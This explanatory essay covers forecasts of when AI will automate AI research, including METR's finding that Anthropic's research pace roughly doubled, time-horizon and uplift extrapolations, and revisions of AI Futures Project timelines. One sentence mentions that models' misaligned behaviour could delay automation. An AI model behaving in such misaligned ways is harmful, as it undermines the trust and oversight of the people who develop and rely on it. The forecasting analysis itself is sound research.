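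When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Newer unreleased models, however, make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

METR then estimated how much of the faster pace was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

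The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may only have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and nobody attributed that to coding agents. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025, and each company has had only one such speedup.

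METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, so its account is compatible with this for that period. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since. OpenAI's faster pace also continued for some time after its break, when agents were too weak to explain it, so a lasting change in the trend is not enough to show that AI is responsible. METR may have had better evidence, but its reasons are redacted. The public evidence therefore supports the doubling of pace better than it supports the 80%.

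News reports simplified the finding. Scripps News said in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had restricted its estimate to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

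### Whether Anthropic has crossed its 2x threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

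METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, went further, concluding from the report and the policy that Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

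The evidence is too uncertain for such a sharp line. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, we can't tell whether a company is just below the threshold or just above it. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and METR warns that a slow stretch before late 2025 may have inflated the ratio.

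The two conditions can also be read in different ways. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold if the policy requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason, but not if it requires AI to double progress by itself.

### From a doubled pace back to research labour

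METR measured overall progress, so Cotra has to convert its result before using it to place Anthropic on Greenblatt's ladder. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if they have doubled the pace of overall progress, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

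Next, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. If computing power grows only at its old rate, labour has to accelerate by the square of the acceleration in algorithms, a factor of 4 to 9. Finally, a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes ever more labour. Cotra estimates about 10x, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

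Doubling overall progress takes a labour acceleration of only 4.3x if a quarter of the added speed is lost, but about 12x under Greenblatt's square-root rule. The same measurement could therefore put Anthropic not far above the 3x level or beyond the 10x level, depending on an assumption about computing power that nobody has tested well.

Cotra observes that her 10x figure is surprisingly close to the 12x from staff polls. The match is weak support, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Respondents may also be thinking of how quickly they finish tasks, while Greenblatt's definition measures how useful the whole staff has become.

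Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues from the assessment that if extra labour has already doubled progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as severe a limit as some economists have claimed. The shortage could still become a severe limit later, as labour keeps growing faster than the supply of chips. He adds that part of the speedup came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. The more of the speedup this explains, the less of it can be attributed to extra labour.

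### What a level gains and loses by leaving out skills

A forecaster who uses these levels doesn't need a complete list of the skills that AI research requires. This helps because AI systems are often superhuman at one part of a job and poor at the next. An agent with weak judgement may still be extremely useful if it can run 50 experiments while a person chooses the next one. It might rank below a competent engineer on a ladder of skills, but its effect on research would show up in Greenblatt's measure.

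These levels are also closer to what worries people about automated AI research. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. METR's assessment found that the pace had doubled, which surprised people who had followed the benchmarks closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

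Levels defined by acceleration can also capture a large speed-up that comes before full replacement. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had argued mainly about full automation and overlooked this possibility. By November, METR thought a doubling was likely, although people were still doing much of the research with AI's help.

A level defined by an AI's effect depends on the company as well as on the AI. If two companies used the same model, the one with far more computing power for experiments would speed up more. Greenblatt chose to measure research labour rather than total progress partly for this reason, though he admits this doesn't avoid the problem entirely. A company's level could fall if it ran short of chips, even if its models stayed the same.

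Effects also take time to appear, because researchers have to learn to use a new model, run experiments with it and train a successor before anyone can see whether the successor came sooner. Most of the evidence stays inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Anyone can run a coding agent on a public benchmark, but outsiders need Anthropic's permission to examine its training records.

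The most serious problem for forecasters is that the number doesn't show what AI still can't do. Research might go twice as fast because agents now complete thousands of small changes, or because they have become good at choosing experiments. The next doubling may require better judgement in the first case, but could come much sooner in the second. The level also doesn't predict how well agents do other kinds of work. Many AI research experiments can be scored quickly, so agents could double the pace of research and still design a billing system that the dental firm can't maintain three years later.

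## How levels are turned into dates

Forecasters predict when AI systems will reach a level by estimating how far they are from it and how fast they are improving. The AI Futures Project has measured the remaining distance in three main ways: as a list of missing abilities, as doublings of the time horizon, and as doublings of the extra speed that AI gives software engineers. The arithmetic is simple in each case, but a reasonable change to one input can move the date by several years.

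### Benchmarks and gaps

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, using a list of missing abilities in a method they call "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimated when AI systems would master RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored about 0.6 when the scaffold could pick the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted a score of 1.5 as mastery, roughly what they thought the best person could achieve in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, and it reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

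A system with that score could still be far from a superhuman coder, because RE-Bench tasks take hours rather than months, come with an automatic score and require little knowledge of large programs. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed what else the system would need and estimated how many months each ability would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. These are the medians:

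| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
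| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. A simulation usually gives a longer median than this sum because each estimate has a long upper tail. For example, Lifland's 80% range for month-long projects ran from 2 to 144 months.

FutureSearch differed most from the other two over work without supplied tests. Its forecasters noted that agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and owed much of their success to small adjustments. They also expected agents on real projects to need memory to keep up with the changing goals of dozens of people. Lifland thought an agent able to run long projects would already have most of the skills for vaguer ones. Agents have since completed very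 large projects when they had a reliable way to check their work, and mostly failed without one. This fits FutureSearch's larger estimate better, though it doesn't show how many months the gap will take to close.

Most of these abilities belong to the whole-project level. Cross-project judgement has no separate row, partly because people still choose the experiments under the definition of a superhuman coder.

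### Crossing gaps in sequence or in parallel

The total also depends on whether the forecast assumes that developers close the gaps one at a time or all at once. Suppose an agent lacks three abilities, and developers need six months to teach it to handle large programs, nine months to teach it to work without supplied tests and 12 months to teach it to manage several connected projects. If they can start on each gap only after closing the previous one, the work takes 27 months. If they can work on all three at once without slowing any of them down, it takes 12 months, the time needed for the longest gap. Counting from January 2027, the agent would be ready in April 2029 in the first case and January 2028 in the second.

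Lifland and Jurkovic add the gaps together, and they wrote their milestones to suit this rule. Each milestone repeats the previous one and adds a requirement, so no system can meet a later one first. But a system can make progress towards several milestones at once. An agent that learns to run month-long projects will get some practice at working with little feedback. If a forecaster measures every gap from today's systems and then adds them, the total counts this shared progress twice.

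Lifland allowed for the overlap when he estimated each gap. For work without supplied tests, he guessed that taking away the feedback on RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months, and he multiplied this by 2 to 10 because the vaguest work gives even less feedback. He then guessed that only 10% to 50% of the result would remain, since reaching the earlier milestones would already have covered the rest. In the example above, if half of each later gap had closed by the time the previous milestone was reached, the total would be 6 + 4.5 + 6, or 16.5 months. The amount of overlap can therefore matter as much as the size of the gaps.

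The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research, by raising the pace of progress exponentially as the gaps close. If the pace quadrupled over the 27 months' worth of progress, the work would take less than 15 calendar months.

With all these steps, the median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to account better for diminishing returns to research, and his median moved to March 2030. The forecasters' overall dates, which included factors outside the model such as geopolitics, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

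### Extrapolating the time horizon

To extrapolate the time horizon, forecasters need only one formula:

t = d × log2(H*/H0)

Here H0 is the present time horizon, H* is the horizon that the level requires, and d is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons, and t is how long those doublings take.

METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a lower bound on the horizons of the best models of spring 2026. A task that takes a person a month (167 working hours) is 10.4 times as long, which is 3.4 doublings away. A project of 100 person-years (200,000 hours) is 12,500 times as long, or 13.6 doublings away.

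The doubling time has changed too. METR (2026) puts the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, at about seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for models since 2023, as of October 2026, as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Press reports on METR's November update put the latest figure at about 3.6 months. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, these rates give:

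| Doubling time | One-month tasks | 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 years (spring 2028) | 7.9 years (spring 2034) |
| 129 days | 1.2 years (mid-2027) | 4.8 years (early 2031) |
| 3.6 months | 1.0 year (spring 2027) | 4.1 years (spring 2030) |

The same press reports suggest a better starting value of 40 hours in November 2026, because according to them the best models can do tasks of about a working week. From there, one-month tasks are 2.1 doublings away and tasks of 100 person-years are 12.3 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach the two targets in mid-2027 and mid-2030. The 40-hour figure depends mostly on estimates of how long tasks take people. If the true horizon were 20 hours, both dates would be one doubling, or 3.6 months, later. A return to a seven-month doubling time would have a larger effect, moving the later date from mid-2030 to early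 2034.

Choosing the target is harder, because the formula doesn't specify which horizon a level requires. In their joint forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic set different requirements for a superhuman coder. Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of ten working years at 80% reliability, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the doubling time stayed constant, agents would reach Jurkovic's target around the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. However, Lifland's simulation gave a median date of August 2027, because it allowed later doublings to take less time and AI to speed up its own development.

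In late 2025, Steve Newman forecast in Second Thoughts that AI coding agents would reach 100-person-year projects in early 2035 with a seven-month doubling time, or in the early 2030s with a four-month one. Progress since then has brought his seven-month date forward by only about a year, to 2034. METR's current rate gives early 2031, close to his faster estimate.

Newman also argued that, barring a breakthrough, OpenAI's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 was clearly inconsistent with the trend. Whether it is inconsistent depends on how long a task the AI must be able to complete. At 129 days per doubling, a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 grows to nearly 700 hours by March 2028, or about four working months. That is tiny compared with 100 person-years, but one reader told Newman that a typical research project takes three or four months. The same reader expected AI to be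 able to automate medium-sized research projects by 2028.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a small test of the method. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that the longest horizon in January was about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The November horizon of a working week is at the upper end of her range, although it comes from a new set of tasks. The long-run doubling time was evidently a poor guide to progress in 2026.

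The faster rate may not last, however. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, calculates that horizons used to grow about 3.3-fold a year and now grow about tenfold. It attributes the faster growth partly to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. The figures from November show no slowdown yet.

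The kind of task also affects the date. Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that horizons are about 20 times longer on work that is easy to check and needs no new ideas. That is 4.3 doublings, so at METR's current rate agents would reach a given task length on such work about a year and a half earlier. Naam found horizons on real work at OpenAI to be 33 times shorter than METR's trend implied. If that gap stayed constant, agents would reach a given task length there about 21 months later than on METR's tasks. Naam's figures are for 80% reliability, so the comparison is rough. Still, a forecaster who uses the horizon from one kind of work to date another could easily be wrong by three years.

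### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer considered the time horizon the best basis for its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether later doublings will come faster. The three therefore preferred to extrapolate coding uplift:

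t = d × log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

U0 is the present uplift and U* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so U − 1 is the extra speed that AI provides. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

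Other figures for the present uplift give very different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Time to 20x | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | The lower estimate in METR's second trial | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because of the selection problems in METR's trial. He also considers a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI makes research labour as a whole 1.7 times as fast.

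In an uplift extrapolation, the target matters much less than the starting value. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32x in the median case, and using 32x instead of 20x adds only three and a half months. With time horizons, the difference between a one-month target and 100 person-years was over ten doublings. Extrapolating uplift therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the target to current uplift. The starting value matters so much because the method extrapolates the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1. Although 2x is less than twice 1.04x, its extra speed is 25 times as large, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or almost two years.

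That is an improvement in principle, because researchers can measure how much AI helps engineers today, while no experiment can show what horizon an Automated Coder will need. However, current measurements of this uplift are poor.

The doubling time has the same problem. The speedup that Anthropic staff reported in surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues got about three and a half months after correcting for the unusually strong model behind the latest figure. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. He argues that employees' exaggeration could explain the trend only if it had grown a lot. The exaggeration may well have grown, because people overstate their speedup when they switch to tasks that AI has made much faster, and better models create more such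 tasks.

Lifland and colleagues also use the revenue of the leading AI company as an anchor. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, then extend this relationship to estimate the matching index score. If the guess were 20 times today's revenue, the index would have to rise by about 20 points, which would take 16 months at 15 points a year. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells to customers instead of using for research. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year, and their medians for the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold.

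### Revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, set the arrival of superhuman coders and the automation of AI research in 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Since then, members of the AI Futures Project have published these medians. The first row is for the superhuman coder and the others are for the slightly less demanding Automated Coder:

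| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No figure | No figure | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | No figure | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | No figure | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a shift of roughly three to five years in the forecast to improvements in the model alone. The new model still used the time horizon to set the requirement for the Automated Coder, which made it fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and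 predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

Forecasts became earlier again in the spring. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group had switched to METR's updated tasks and added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The new data showed a faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced the 80% horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. At about the same time, Greenblatt, who is not a member of the group, wrote for Redwood Research that he had raised his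 probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly below 30%.

In August the forecasters changed their methods more than their dates. Each now combined the time horizon, uplift and revenue using personal weights. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him almost the same date, but this only weakly supports the date because he had estimated the parameters for all three himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, but they admitted that their existing views could have influenced their choices. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values.

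The three also disagreed about how far to trust their shared model. Kokotajlo mostly accepted its result. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same in April 2025, when his model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he thought the later date now looked more accurate. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He thought it plausible that models' misaligned behaviour and unreliable reasoning would delay it more than any lack of technical skill would.

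The three forecasters' ranges differ far more than their medians. Lifland and colleagues give 80% ranges that all begin in the first half of 2027, but end in April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. In August, they specified that their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so some of the changes in the table may reflect different assumptions about regulation or a voluntary slowdown.

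### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasters can also estimate dates by comparing actual progress with the detailed predictions in *AI 2027*. If events are moving at a steady fraction of the scenario's pace, they can stretch the rest of its calendar to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually everything) would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

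The percentage depends on which predictions the graders count and how they combine them. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while combining individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the second method worse.

Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for most of the 65%. The graders estimated that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue had reached 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The uplift figure is low partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Even so, uplift was far behind the prediction, and it is the measure closest to the Automated Coder.

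Progress was slower than the scenario predicted but faster than most other forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

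### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months after the August update, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is higher than the Automated Coder because the AI must replace researchers as well as programmers. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

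Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which had appeared five days earlier. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
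|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only results with a 1.7x effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

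Two simpler calculations gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better AI software alone can drive ever faster improvement. A few days earlier, Cotra had noted that a naive extrapolation gives the same result if the acceleration compounds.

Most of these methods depend on data from one company, and METR's estimate of that company's speedup is very uncertain, so the agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date in the table comes from a model in which the 1.7x effect had been very unlikely. The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the effect, but this does not correct whatever made the model wrong, and they could not yet settle on an explanation. When they also required the simulations to show a smaller effect of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.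 They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Naam rejects such forecasts on the basis of AI companies' internal data. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. At METR's current doubling time, a factor of 111 is a delay of nearly two and a half years. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks while people choose the tasks and check the results. A superhuman AI researcher would have to choose the tasks and check the results itself, so its date depends on how soon AI can do that too.

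## Does reaching one level tell us when the next will come?

Forecasters estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending trends from work agents can already do to work they can't do yet. The lower levels of a ladder help with this only if progress at those levels carries over to the higher ones and the ladder shows roughly how far apart the levels are. Forecasters disagree about whether either condition holds.

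### Whether larger projects need new skills

Those who expect progress to carry over argue that long work needs mostly the same skills as short work, so an agent that can plan, notice its mistakes and correct them for a day can do the same for a month. For example, the dental firm's agent might have a habit of rerunning the old tests whenever a number looks odd, which would be as useful in the third month of work on the billing system as it was on the export button. On this view, an agent needs many new skills to move from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but few to move from one-year projects to ten-year ones. Each doubling of the time horizon should therefore take less time than the one before, which is superexponential growth.

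Some also argue that growth in time horizons must eventually become superexponential, because an AI system at least as good as people at work of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate never reaches. But this argument gives no date for the speed-up. It also means that anyone who thought a horizon of ten years would be enough has to require a longer one. And the premise that such a system's horizon would be infinite is doubtful for METR's measure, which uses only the times of people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after generations of mathematicians had failed. An AI system that could do half of all tasks like that might already surpass every expert, with a horizon of only seven years.

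Steve Newman disagrees because he expects large projects to need new skills. An engineer with two months can spend the first two weeks building rough versions of three designs before choosing one, a choice that two-day projects leave no time to practise. Long projects also give AI developers less to train on. If a model learns from whether each attempt succeeds, a company can collect many results from ten-minute tasks in the time a long project takes to produce one.

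Ryan Greenblatt's posts for Redwood Research contain evidence for both sides. He believes growth on easy-to-verify tasks is already well into the superexponential range, because an agent that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes has no obvious limit. He had expected this somewhat later. But he finds that agents' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, and doesn't transfer well between fields. He suggests that outside heavily trained fields, judgement comes mostly from pretraining, which may be advancing two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

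Error correction may therefore carry over while judgement does not. But Greenblatt's conclusions rest on his own experiments and others' demonstrations, and nobody has published a series of measured horizons for easy-to-verify tasks to show that the doubling time is getting shorter.

### What each view predicts for the time horizon

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The line should bend upwards if skills carry over to larger projects. If each larger size of project needs new skills, the line should stay straight at best, and flatten wherever those skills are hard to train.

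Suppose the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

t = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

The table applies this formula to a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 and METR's doubling time of 129 days:

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after eight months | Time to reach 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 63 hours | 2.7 years |
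| The same time | 59 hours | 4.8 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 56 hours | 9.4 years |

In the first row, an unlimited number of doublings would take only 1,290 days, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. Yet by November 2026 the three predictions were only seven hours apart. That gap is too small for us to tell which is right, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ran from about 5 to 66 hours. We can't tell from the new tasks METR introduced that month either, because their lengths are mostly estimates.

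Longer records help a little with predicting when the next level will come. METR compared three curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that a constant doubling time fitted much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. But the comparison leaves out most of the recent progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated the test. Progress had sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was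 two to three times as steep.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two lines to each measure, with the break between them in April 2024 for the ECI (a 90% acceleration) and October 2024 for the time horizon (40%). The two lines suggest that a change in training methods sped up progress once. If skills carried over, doubling times should keep getting shorter even without another such change. However, several curves that bend upwards fitted almost as well on each measure, so the result only slightly favours a single break.

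Even a clear bend would not prove that planning skills had carried over. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's longer tasks also require more specialised knowledge. A model could score higher by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at planning long tasks.

The 2026 data count against one version of Newman's view. The time horizon has kept growing quickly up to about a working week, so either any new skills that tasks of this length require have not held agents back much, or companies have made up for them with extra effort. But Newman is mainly concerned with projects that take many months or years, and METR has not yet measured horizons that long.

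### Why a list of levels does not show the pace

Suppose agents reached the first level of a ladder at the start of 2023, the second at the start of 2025 and the third at the start of 2026. The first gap was two years and the second was one, so progress seems to be accelerating. If the gaps keep halving, agents will reach the fourth level in mid-2026 and every later level before 2027.

Suppose somebody splits the second level in two, because writing code that works is easier than writing code that also fits the program. Agents managed the easier half at the start of 2024. The ladder now has dates in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, so progress looks steady and the next level should arrive at the start of 2027. Splitting the third level instead, with the easier half reached in mid-2025, would make progress seem to be speeding up even more, although the agents and their release dates are the same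 in every version.

A ladder is only an ordinal scale, so it is consistent with all of these versions. To describe pace, a forecaster needs an interval scale, which has equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale, for levels or anything else. When a model's score rises from 40% to 60%, the score has gone up by half, but the model hasn't necessarily become 50% more capable. The last few points might make no practical difference, or they might make a system safe to use.

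The choice of scale still matters with the time horizon, even though it seems a better measure because hours are real units. Lewis calculates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's tasks, so the same results look steady on a chart of scores and explosive on a chart of hours. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, this increase was larger than all previous progress combined, but hardly anyone believes Opus 4.6 was that large an advance. In doublings, the increase was 1.3, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

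Lewis thinks the gaps between models on the ECI come largely from the curve Epoch AI chose to relate scores to capability. In one comparison, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark results almost exactly as well as the usual S-shaped curve. The choice of curve has little effect on the broad trend, but it changes the distances between individual models. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, we could infer only the order of the models from their scores.

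Lewis suspects that the acceleration of 2024 was an artefact, partly because METR's tasks vary in length. The shortest are single actions, while the longer ones are chains of steps. Suppose one model gets 98% of steps right and the next gets 99%. They do almost equally well on single steps, but on a chain of 50 steps the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 61%. Scores would therefore rise faster once models had mastered the short tasks, even if the models improved at a constant rate. The ECI may have a similar fault, because many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested the kind of reasoning that new models were good at. Lewis considers his evidence for this far from conclusive.

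### What a measure without equal steps can still predict

A forecaster can reply that predicting a particular outcome doesn't require equal steps of capability. Suppose the dental firm will let an agent convert its old invoices once the agent makes at most one mistake in 10,000. It tests the best model each January and finds one mistake in 100, then one in 300, then one in 900. If the mistake rate keeps falling threefold a year, agents will meet the requirement in a little over two years. This forecast assumes that the pattern will continue, but not that each threefold fall is the same amount of progress.

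Lewis accepts much of this. He notes that football analysts can find statistics that predict wins without capturing what makes a great player. He recommends asking about concrete outcomes instead of general capability, and considers money the least bad overall measure, because the price people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement. But money is only loosely related to capability. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect.

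This reply supports forecasts based on coding uplift better than those based on capability levels. Researchers can measure uplift repeatedly and check whether a pattern holds. But agents reach the whole-project level only once, so a forecaster who knows that date has no earlier cases to show how long the step to cross-project judgement takes.

Without such cases, forecasters have to assume the distance between levels. METR's simpler timelines model measures it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In the model, raising the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 73% to 88% takes the same factor again. The range is wide because the inputs are educated guesses, but readers can see the assumption and change it.

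### Levels that agents reach out of order

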